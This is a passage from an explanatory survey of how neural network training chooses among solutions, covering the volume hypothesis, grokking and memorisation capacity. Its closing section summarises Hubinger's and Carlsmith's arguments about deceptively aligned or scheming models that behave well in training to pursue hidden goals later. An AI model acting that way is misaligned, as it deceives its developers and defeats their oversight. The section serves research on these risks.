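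The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so Peleg and Hein object that it does not apply to practical ones. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that in 2020 Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they approximated finite-width Bayesian networks by random sampling.

### Sixteen handwritten digits

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, gave guess-and-check its name, and directly compared real trained networks with randomly sampled ones. According to Peleg and Hein, Chiang's group found that the two had similar accuracy on new images when their training losses were similar. Chiang's group concluded that the architecture explains most of generalisation and that the bias of gradient descent is secondary.

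If every output of a network doubles, its classifications stay the same, but its loss falls because it gives higher probabilities to the same correct answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each network's output by a measure of the overall size of its weights before calculating the training loss they used to group networks.

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks for each method. When each starting weight came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, trained networks classified 83.6% of new images correctly and random ones 82.8%. When the starting weights were instead scaled to the size of each layer, which is a standard method, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The random networks' accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling a whole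 layer of a ReLU network of this kind does not change its classifications.

The large starting weights had in effect stopped training early. They produced large outputs, so once a network had classified all 16 images correctly, its loss and gradient were close to zero and its weights hardly moved. The trained networks in the original comparison resembled random ones because gradient descent had done little more than find a network that fit the images.

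Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but their loss was still above zero, so training could continue. Their average accuracy on new images rose from 82.5% to 95%. For this task, then, the networks that gradient descent tends to find are a small part of those that fit the training data.

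Peleg and Hein compared networks after a single pass through the training data with random networks that had comparable normalised losses. The trained networks were more accurate at the same loss, which suggests that their advantage doesn't come only from training for longer after the network already fits the data.

### Width and depth

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that widening a network increases the share of good solutions, because wider random networks were more accurate than narrower ones with similar normalised losses. Peleg and Hein found that this result depends on the normalisation. They instead divided the output by its greatest sensitivity to small changes in the image, which better estimates how far images lie from the boundary between the two classes. With this normalisation, wider random networks were less accurate than narrower ones in the same range of losses.

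The experiments mainly compared the average accuracy of all networks that fitted the training data, which avoided having to choose a normalisation. They varied the width of LeNet from 269 weights to 43,746 and included similar tests on two other architectures. Trained networks became more accurate as width increased, but the accuracy of random networks mostly stayed the same, as did the probability that a randomly drawn network would fit the training data. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from gradient descent. Wider trained networks also left more distance between the images and the class boundary.

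The effect of depth differed between experiments, so they do not establish a general rule. When Peleg and Hein added layers, random networks got worse and trained networks got worse or stayed level. Because depth affected both in a similar way, they attributed the effect to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when more data are available. Depth helped random sampling in the matrix factorisations that Alexander and colleagues analysed. It also helped in an earlier experiment in Zhang's *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), where a small network had to separate points arranged in spirals.

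The trends for both width and depth were the same with 128 images of 0 and 7 as with 32, so they are less likely to be limited to the smallest training sets. However, distinguishing a 0 from a 7 is an easy task.

### Measuring volume with simulated molecules

Other experiments have favoured the volume hypothesis. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated a network as a physical system, with its weights as the positions of particles and its loss as their energy. They simulated the particles with molecular dynamics methods and estimated how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume entropy, so the most common networks at a given loss are the "high-entropy" ones.

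At low training loss, the most common networks in many of the tasks did at least as well on test data as networks trained with carefully tuned gradient descent. In one task, though, their advantage faded when the layers were 1,000 units wide. The version of the paper published in 2026 also reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps gradient descent but not random sampling.

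Members of the same group found a larger advantage in tasks that show grokking, in which a trained network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. Gradient descent lowers the loss so quickly that the weights get stuck in a region that generalises badly. The regions that generalise well are larger, but the path of training delays the weights from reaching them.

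### Counting binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile these findings. Peleg and Hein had mostly used 32 examples or fewer, and Yang and colleagues had generally used more, so perhaps the advantage of gradient descent shrinks as the training set grows. Testing this required random networks that fit hundreds of examples from ten classes, which guess-and-check is far too slow to find.

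Every weight in their main layers was either +1 or −1, which made the number of possible networks finite. Their smallest network had 75,958 parameters, and so about 10^22,866 possible settings. For each A and Q, they wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. When A equals the total number of training images, the Q with the largest g is the number of test images that a random network will almost certainly get right if it fits the training data.

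They estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy. One can picture a table with a cell for every pair (A, Q). The algorithm walks from one network to another and keeps an estimate of g for each cell, starting at 1 everywhere. Each step goes as follows:

1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and find the cell of the resulting network.
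2. Move to that network with probability g(current cell)/g(new cell), using the current estimates, or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the cell where the walk now stands by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.

If one cell contains a thousand times as many networks as its neighbour, a walk that accepted every move would spend a thousand times as long in the larger cell. Here, each visit to a cell raises that cell's estimate and makes the walk less likely to return. Once the larger cell's estimate is a thousand times the smaller cell's, the walk spends equal time in both. With the initial f, reaching that ratio takes only about seven extra visits to the larger cell.

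Such large adjustments leave the estimates rough. Whenever the walk has visited all cells about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root, resets the visit counts and continues with smaller adjustments. Pakman and colleagues stopped when a visit changed an estimate by less than one part in 100,000.

The walk can reach rare networks because it changes only a few weights at a time, whereas guess-and-check starts over after each failure. The walk is still slow, because every proposed network has to classify all 10,000 test images. The researchers considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies inside a range of ten percentage points. They divided this range into overlapping parts and ran a separate walk in each, occasionally exchanging networks between them. The slowest run took 645 hours.

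### Results for 30, 300 and 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. They tested a base network, a slightly deeper one with 76,282 parameters and a wider one with 151,862. For comparison, they trained the same binary networks with a method that keeps a real-valued copy of each weight for the gradient steps and uses only its sign to compute the output. In some runs of this method each step used the whole training set, and in others it used a small batch.

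Each cell of the table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly by networks found with random sampling, with gradient descent on the whole training set, and with gradient descent on small batches, in that order.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
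| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient descent did better in every case, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. Averaged over the six rows, full-set training led by 26.8 percentage points with 30 examples, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. The average leads for small-batch training were 23.2, 10.2 and 8.5 points.

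The lead shrank mostly between 30 and 300 examples, falling in all twelve comparisons. Between 300 and 600 it fell in eight and rose in four. Three of these rises were about one point or less, small compared with the variation between training runs. In the fourth, for the deeper network on MNIST with full-set training, the lead rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

Training on small batches gave a smaller lead than training on the full set in 16 of the 18 cases. Some defenders of the volume hypothesis suggest that random variation between batches brings training closer to sampling, which would explain this result. But small-batch training may also have worked less well at the one learning rate the researchers used.

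Greater width helped random sampling slightly in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect. The effects of depth were mixed. Pakman and colleagues think these differences depend on the particular networks and data.

### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's own bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. With few examples, the networks that fit the training data vary widely in accuracy, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. As the number of examples grows, the accuracies of the networks that fit cluster around one level, which moves closer to the accuracy of trained networks.

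The figures support this trend, but they don't show whether the gap would close with more data. In all six rows, random sampling with 600 examples was less accurate than either kind of gradient descent with 300.

The trend also depends partly on how one measures the gap. Differences in percentage points tend to shrink when both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the random base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained on the full set of 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

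Even when the gap is smaller, trained networks may be no more typical of those that fit, because the number of networks falls off more steeply on both sides of the most common accuracy as the training set grows. For the base network on MNIST, the gap under full-set training fell from 30.2 to 13.5 points. If the logarithm of the number of networks followed a parabola, a fivefold increase in its curvature would leave the trained networks just as rare as before. In most cases the researchers could not check this directly, because the range of accuracies they counted did not include those of the trained networks.

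Data size alone also cannot explain the results of Yang and colleagues. Their training sets had 40 to 2,500 examples, with 250 for MNIST, so the sizes overlapped with those Pakman and colleagues used. With 300 MNIST examples, Pakman and colleagues still found that gradient descent led by 6.5 to 16.6 points.

The two studies differ in other ways that may matter. Yang and colleagues used continuous weights. They also compared networks at a low training loss, while Pakman and colleagues accepted any network that classified the training images correctly. Reaching a low loss can require a network to separate the classes clearly, and Peleg and Hein found that networks with wider separation tended to be more accurate. Running both methods on the same network and data, with the same standard for fitting, would show how much of the disagreement comes from these choices.

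### Different versions of the volume hypothesis

Researchers use the term "volume hypothesis" for different claims. Pakman and colleagues use it to mean that, among weight settings with no training error, those with low error on new data fill a large volume. They note that others have recently defined it in terms of the volume of regions with low training error, whether or not the networks there generalise. Chiang and colleagues also claimed that the bias of gradient descent is secondary.

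There is strong evidence that the architecture has a useful bias, because random networks found without gradient descent still do much better than guessing. Those that fitted 600 examples classified 65.6% to 77.1% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. Peleg and Hein's random networks reached 82.8% with 16 examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

The claim that gradient descent adds little is much weaker. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, proper training reduced the error from about 17% to 4%. The binary networks with 600 examples also made noticeably fewer errors after training. Mingard and colleagues could be right that the function prior rules out the vast majority of bad functions, even if gradient descent greatly affects accuracy among the remaining functions.

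Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. They point out that whether a network generalises also depends on the correct answers for new inputs. For parity, which the architecture disfavours, the most common networks may generalise badly.

### Larger networks and language models

Theory gives some reason to expect random sampling to work with enough data. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues for deep networks required each weight to take one of a fixed number of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a similar result for deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a small network of width w can reproduce the correct outputs to within a chosen precision, and that the learner draws at random from the networks of width W and depth D that fit n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the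 share of new inputs on which its outputs are off by more than about that precision is at most

(C · w · W · D · log q + log(1/δ)) / n

where C depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. The quantity q takes the place of the number of possible values per weight.

With continuous weights, exact copies of the small network inside the large one have no volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the small network's behaviour survives small changes to every weight. In a deep network the effects of these changes can build up from layer to layer, so log q can grow in proportion to the depth of the small network.

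If w is 10, W is 1,000 and D is 3, wWD alone is 30,000, and the numerator also includes C and log q. The bound is useful only when n is larger than the whole numerator, so for a network of this size it is uninformative when the training set has a few hundred examples. It is also only an upper limit on the error of random networks, so gradient descent could do better.

Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. The random network must then fit the wrong labels too, but it still agrees with the true function on most new inputs if there are enough examples and few enough errors. Their proof adds a small part to the network that produces a narrow spike at each mislabeled input and leaves the rest of the function almost unchanged. This construction only shows that enough suitable networks exist, so the random network need not work this way.

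The experiments cover small networks, and those with the most careful counts use binary weights. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate basic geometric effects rather than model large-scale training. Their method would be much harder to apply to a network with billions of continuous weights, because every step requires testing a new network on the full data.

None of these studies has sampled all the weights of a language model. Yang and colleagues included a task based on a language model for chemistry, but they kept the model fixed and sampled only a small network on top of it that predicted a number. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports results for networks with attention layers, as in transformers, but these networks learned only modular arithmetic. After memorising new examples with noisy labels, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those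 trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, fell to about 75%. Networks that agree on the original task can therefore respond very differently to further training, which comparisons of test accuracy alone would miss.

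## Whether training prefers memorising or generalising solutions

Addition modulo 113 is a good test of whether a network memorises or generalises, because researchers know the rule and can list every answer. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113. The complete table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log2 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to store.

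### The rule and the table in bits

Suppose the training set is 30% of the table, or 3,831 entries. Storing their answers takes about 26,000 bits. If a program for the rule is 1,000 bits long, the universal prior gives it about 2^25,000 times as much weight as a program that stores the answers. Storing the answers takes fewer bits than the rule only if the training set has 146 examples or fewer. The answers to 146 examples take 996 bits, and the answers to 147 take 1,003.

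Suppose someone replaces 5% of the training answers, 192 of them, with wrong ones. The rule alone no longer fits, but a program can combine it with a list of exceptions. Specifying which 192 of the 3,831 entries are exceptions takes about 1,090 bits, and giving their answers takes another 1,310. The rule and the list together take about 3,400 bits, still far fewer than the table. Even if 80% of the answers are wrong, using the rule saves about 0.65 bits per example, so the total saving exceeds the length of the rule after about 1,530 examples. If all the answers are random, no program is shorter than the table.

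A learner that looked for the shortest program would memorise small or random training sets. If the data followed a rule, it would switch to that rule once there was enough data that memorising it took a longer program. With noisy data, it would store the exceptions and follow the rule everywhere else, so it would still answer correctly on new inputs.

The 1,000 bits are an assumption, and the lengths that matter are those in the network's own language. A network has no built-in instruction for taking remainders, and storing an answer in its weights may take more or less than 6.82 bits. The crossover could therefore be far from 147, but there should still be one, since only the table grows with the data.

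### Random labels and the capacity to memorise

Chiyuan Zhang and others showed in 2017, as Pakman and colleagues recount, that convolutional networks, a common design for images, can memorise random labels and still generalise well on structured data. Classical learning theory had suggested that a network able to fit arbitrary labels would generalise badly. A lack of capacity to memorise therefore cannot be why networks generalise. The count in bits explains both results, but so do explanations based on volume, weight norm or the path of training, so the experiment does not help to choose between them.

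Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data language models can memorise. They trained models on uniformly random data, which contain no pattern, so any information a model stored about its training data had to be memorised. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of the GPT family. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, could therefore store about 675 megabytes.

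Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, from made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. If there are V possible labels and the model gives the right one probability p, they count log2 V + log2 p bits as stored. This is zero for a uniform guess and log2 V when the model is certain and correct.

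The result also depends on how long training lasts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured memorisation in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of a language model stays fixed. One adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. For several other models, measured memorisation was zero on the largest dataset. Within 16,000 steps, those models' adapters had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens, but no single sequence had become predictable enough to count as memorised. The paper therefore treats its capacity estimates as lower bounds.

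When data do contain patterns, a model's capacity can affect whether it memorises or generalises. Morris's group found that models memorise until they are full, and that with still more data they store less about individual examples and begin to generalise. Comparing solutions by their length in bits would put the change earlier, because the rule becomes shorter than a table of the examples long before the table fills the network. Song and Ye did find that small transformers with room for a whole training set of arithmetic could generalise without memorising it first.

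### Grokking

Larger networks often memorise first and generalise only much later, which is the grokking mentioned earlier. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, whose accuracy on new inputs suddenly rose from chance to nearly 100%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later identified the method a transformer had learned for modular addition by the end of training.

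The method places the numbers at 113 equally spaced points on a circle. Moving a steps and then b steps ends at the same point as moving a + b steps, and every full turn removes 113 from the total. Adding angles therefore gives the remainder automatically. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, describe exact weights that carry this out in a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit adds a wave that depends on one input to a wave that depends on the other, then squares the sum. The square contains the product of the two waves, and

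2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

so it contains a wave in the sum A + B. The output weights compare this with a wave for each possible answer. Over many units with differently shifted waves, the unwanted terms cancel and the correct answer gets the highest score. The same waves work for all 12,769 entries, so a new training example requires no new weights.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the late improvement to a difference in weight norm between the memorising and generalising solutions. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers. Higher scores require larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm. In their account, the network learns an inefficient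 memorising circuit quickly and an efficient generalising circuit slowly. Training then shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, because that lowers the sum of the loss and the weight decay penalty.

This resembles the count in bits, especially if weight norm tracks description length, as *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves for looped networks. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every new example, while the generalising circuit does not change. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Weight decay acts on both circuits, so its strength should not affect that size.

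Varma and colleagues tested these predictions with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They used random labels to get networks that only memorise. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the waves accounted for more than 95% of the output's overall size. To produce the same scores, memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while generalising networks needed the same norm regardless of dataset size. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

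### Networks that return to memorising

The researchers' more surprising prediction was that grokking could be reversed, which they call "ungrokking". They trained a network on the full table until it had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset of the same examples. No example contradicted the rule, but when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell almost to zero. The drop was sharp and occurred at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay.

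Ungrokking is the best evidence in this group of experiments for the view that training prefers solutions with a smaller weight norm. These networks began the second stage with the generalising solution, so they should have kept it if the early path of training determined the outcome. Instead, whether they kept it depended on the amount of data, as expected if training favours the solution with the smaller norm. The volume hypothesis could explain this result only if memorising solutions fill more weight space when the dataset is small, which the experiment did not measure.

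Close to the critical size, the memorising and generalising circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. To look for this, the researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. In at least six networks, accuracy rose late in training and ended at a middling level, with one reaching 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised completely, and might have looked like mixtures if training had stopped sooner.

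The critical size in these networks was therefore somewhat below 1,500 examples, but probably well above 147. Storing 1,500 answers takes about 10,000 bits, so the rule appears to take up much more of the network's capacity, relative to a stored answer, than the 1,000 bits assumed above. This supports the sceptics' point that we can learn little about a particular network from a program length measured on some other machine. There was a crossover from memorising to generalising, as predicted, but nobody could have calculated where it would fall from the length of an ordinary program.

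Varma and colleagues see their explanation's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation. Networks can grok without weight decay, but they do so more slowly, and it is often much harder to get them to grok at all. The researchers suspect that gradient descent has some other effect that also favours efficient circuits and adds to the effect of weight decay.

### Why memorisation can come first

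According to the low-hanging fruit argument, a simple solution can still take a long time to learn. A network can lower its loss by storing one answer at a time, but the circle method helps little until the network has matching waves at the inputs and the output.

Varma and colleagues built a small simulation to show that this is enough to cause grokking. The output is the sum of two fixed tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training inputs. The strength of each table is the product of two adjustable numbers. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so a product of small numbers grows slowly at first. If one number starts at zero, the other starts at s, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the output stays constant, the time until the product reaches 1 is roughly proportional to ln(4/s²). This is 6.0 for s = 0.1 and 15.2 for s = 0.001, so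 the table with the smaller s takes about two and a half times as long. The actual delay can be much longer, because the gradient of the loss shrinks once the memorising table fits the training data.

With these starting values, the simulation produced grokking. When both tables grew at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss. When the generalising table was the less efficient of the two, the test loss never fell.

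Song and Ye measured the two speeds in real transformers. They used division modulo a prime number, with half of each table as training data, and varied the width of a two-layer transformer from 10 to 1,000. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same networks on random labels that contained as many bits as the arithmetic data. The number of passes through the data was roughly

12.07 × e^(11.1f)

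where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels fill. If the labels fill half of it, memorisation takes about 3,100 passes. In a network five times as large they fill a tenth, and it takes about 37.

Larger networks also generalised sooner, but size sped up generalising less than memorising. Small networks therefore found the rule before they could memorise the data, while large ones memorised first. For the prime 113, the training labels contain about 43,000 bits, which a transformer of this kind needs about 55,000 parameters to store. Networks somewhat above that size could store all the labels, but they still generalised without delay. Grokking began only at larger sizes, near the point where memorising became as fast as generalising.

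Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal predicted the order of the observed starting points of grokking almost exactly. However, grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction, and the gap changed with the training settings. Extended to larger primes, Song and Ye's formulas implied that no network would grok in all ten runs above about 168. In tests, networks still grokked in all ten runs in five cases at 173, 181 and 191, but in none at 193, 197 or 199. A network may also memorise while it is learning the rule, so their measure of generalisation time does not isolate a single process.

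These results support the view that the path of training matters, at least for the order in which solutions appear. We could not predict from the simplicity of the solutions alone that a network would memorise first and then abandon that solution. But both the small and the large networks eventually used the general rule, so simplicity may still determine where training ends up if it lasts long enough.

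### Data with wrong answers

Doshi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 examples, after replacing some of the answers with random ones. With 35% of the answers corrupted, the rule and a list of exceptions would take about 16,000 bits, compared with about 31,000 for a list of all the training answers, if the rule takes 1,000 bits as before.

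Without weight decay, the networks fitted nearly all the corrupted answers and were still nearly perfect on new inputs, as the count predicts. The two abilities largely relied on different hidden units. Units with regular waves implemented the rule, and when the researchers removed the least regular units, accuracy fell on the corrupted answers but stayed high on new inputs. When nearly all the answers were corrupted or there were very few examples, the networks memorised everything and did no better than chance on new inputs, also as predicted.

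Weight decay made the networks drop the exceptions. They first fitted all the training data and generalised, and then their training accuracy fell from 100% to about 65%. They now gave the true answers for the corrupted examples, although they had never seen those answers. Description length does not clearly favour either outcome, because listing the exceptions takes about as many bits as encoding the training answers using a program that states only the rule and the 35% error rate. Weight decay favours dropping the exceptions because it penalises only the information a network stores in its weights.

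Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, went further and corrupted up to 80% of the training answers for addition modulo 113. They also used half of the table, 6,384 examples, so by the count above the rule would still save about 3,200 bits. Their ReLU networks fitted the corrupted answers but did poorly on new inputs, so they seemed not to have learned the rule.

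To see whether the network had learned the rule anyway, Liu and Lu broke the weights of every hidden unit into waves and kept only the strongest one. The filtered network was almost perfect on new inputs. The removed waves could still reproduce many of the corrupted answers but hardly generalised. The shifts of the remaining waves also matched the pattern that addition requires. Selecting the strongest wave would not produce this match, which suggests that the filter did not supply the rule itself, even though it assumes that the rule consists of waves.

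The count therefore correctly implied that the rule is worth learning from such noisy data, but it predicted the network's answers incorrectly. A program's list of exceptions affects only the inputs on the list, whereas the weights that store exceptions in these networks also change the scores for other inputs and can outweigh the rule. Liu and Lu recovered much less of the rule when they tried to separate it from the exceptions by selecting whole units instead of waves, so the rule and the exceptions were spread over the same units in their networks.

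Liu and Lu also found that networks fit the wrong answers slightly earlier than the right ones. This is unexpected because other researchers have found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Liu and Lu attribute the order to training on the whole dataset at each step, where a wrong answer can produce a larger gradient than a right one. They saw a similar order on handwritten digits, but the difference in speed was not large. Like the delay in grokking, the order depends on the steps of training and would not follow from a prior over finished solutions.

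### How much weight space the solutions fill

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* measured volume, unlike the experiments described so far. It did this for one-layer transformers on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67, two of which the transformers learned after a delay. The researchers used Yang and colleagues' molecular dynamics method and limited the weights to a range that included the values reached in normal training.

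The most common networks at a low training loss had a large advantage on the tasks that showed grokking. The researchers also found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising, meaning that training did not have to cross a stretch of especially rare networks. This counts against an earlier theory by Rubin and colleagues, who compared grokking to a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing. When the researchers fixed the weight norm at 30, which prevents grokking, the advantage of the most common networks became much smaller but did not disappear.

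These results fit the volume hypothesis about where training ends up and the path-based view of why it takes so long. They do not show that training can easily reach the larger region. Two networks with the same loss and accuracy can be far apart in weight space, so a map of only loss and accuracy could miss an obstacle between them.

The same team built an experimental training method, WanD, from its sampling procedure. On modular addition, WanD generalised about as well and as quickly as AdamW, with almost no delay, and it often found solutions with a large weight norm. Generalising on this task therefore doesn't require a small norm, and norm alone cannot explain grokking. These findings are consistent with the ungrokking results, which concern training where weight decay does penalise the norm.

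### The volume around one trained network

Mapping a large network's entire weight space takes too much computation, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume around a single trained network. They moved in a straight line from its weights until the outputs differed too much from the original ones. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, and usually set the limit at an average of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The points reachable this way form the network's neighbourhood, and its local volume is the probability that a random initialisation falls inside it.

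The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is a description length, much like Bushnaq's C(w*, ε). However, Scherlis and Belrose require the outputs to match only on average over a sample of inputs. They also count only one region, even if many others compute the same function, for example with the same units in a different order.

In a network with n weights, if one can move a distance r in some direction, that direction contributes to the volume in proportion to r^n. The basic method is therefore to draw random directions, find r for each and average r^n. With 4,810 weights, as in the smallest network tested, a 1% larger r makes a direction's contribution about 6 × 10^20 times as large, so the largest r in the sample determines almost the whole result.

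Random directions rarely point along the longest parts of the region. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with a radius of 10. A random direction combines all the axes, so it usually meets the boundary at a distance of about 1.4. With 4,810 weights, the basic method would typically underestimate the volume by a factor of about 10^4,086.

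Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by trying flatter directions more often and correcting for the extra attempts. To find these directions, they used the record of past squared gradients that the Adam training method keeps for each weight. In some directions, the weights could change without limit. For example, certain pixels in a set of handwritten digits were never used, so changing the weights attached to them had no effect. Such directions would make an ordinary volume infinite, but the volume here stays finite because the starting distribution gives very large weights almost no probability.

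The improved estimates are still likely to be too low, but they are very unlikely to be much too high. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an estimate is at least k times the true volume is at most 1/k. If two estimates for the same network differ, the larger one is therefore probably more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in two ways, to compare networks that generalise well with ones that do not. One network was trained normally on labelled photographs. The other, "poisoned" network was also trained to do badly on a separate set of photographs, so it reached a low training loss but generalised worse. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume with both the basic and the improved method. The difference appeared both on photographs outside the training set and on training photographs, where the two networks behaved almost identically.

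Early in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume because the extra demand slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time its errors on new photographs began to diverge from the normal network's. Local volume generally shrank during training in both networks, and also in Pythia 31M, a small language model. We would expect this if a network's description grows as it learns more.

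For the trained Pythia model, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, more than ten times the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris's group found language models can memorise. The two figures measure different things, because a network's exact behaviour also reflects its random starting weights. But much of the gap could come from underestimating the volume. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they do not know how accurate their estimates are. This also weakens the comparison between the two image classifiers, since the method could underestimate the volume around one more than around the other.

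The poisoned network also had to get certain images wrong, so it is not surprising that its behaviour takes more bits to describe. The experiment supports the claim that networks which generalise badly tend to occupy smaller regions. It does not test whether gradient descent chooses regions by their size. Scherlis and Belrose separate these questions in a formula for two regions A and B that both have a low training loss:

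log(chance of ending in A ÷ chance of ending in B) = log(volume of A ÷ volume of B) + log(density in A ÷ density in B)

Density here means how much more often training ends at a typical point of a region than random starting weights would land there. If training sampled solutions purely by volume, the density term would be zero. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that this holds for real networks and defend the weaker claim that the volume term is larger than the density term. Their experiments estimated only the volume term. They suggest estimating the whole effect by measuring how many starting weights lead to each trained behaviour.

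## What the priors have been used to argue about deceptive models

A model might behave exactly as its developers want throughout training, but only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) calls such a model deceptively aligned, and Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls it a schemer. It gives the same answers in training as an honest model, so nobody can tell the two apart by their behaviour there. They are programs that fit the same data but differ on new inputs, so researchers have used simplicity and speed priors to argue about which one training would find.

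### A short goal and general reasoning

Hubinger assumes that training is so thorough that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can do well. He compares three kinds of model to people who follow the Bible. The weights of the first kind spell out the intended goal, much as Jesus shares God's values. The weights of the second contain a pointer to the model's knowledge of that goal, much as Martin Luther does whatever he finds in the text. The third has some unrelated long-term goal and works out from it that it should behave well for now, like Blaise Pascal, who has goals of his own but obeys because he expects punishment otherwise.

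In this simplified picture, each model consists of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three kinds need much the same knowledge and planning, so the difference in length comes from the goal. A more complicated intended goal makes the first two kinds longer. The deceptive kind can always use the simplest long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out the intended behaviour as it runs. Hubinger concludes that a simplicity prior favours deception if the intended goal is complicated enough, but he does not know by how much. He thinks developers could perhaps overcome a gap of 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, but 10,000 bits might force them to redesign training.

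Carlsmith doubts that the saving is large. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A deceptive model needs these concepts anyway, to know how to behave in training, so it saves only the difference in the number of parameters needed to point to one concept instead of another. Even with 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer need not take more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model.

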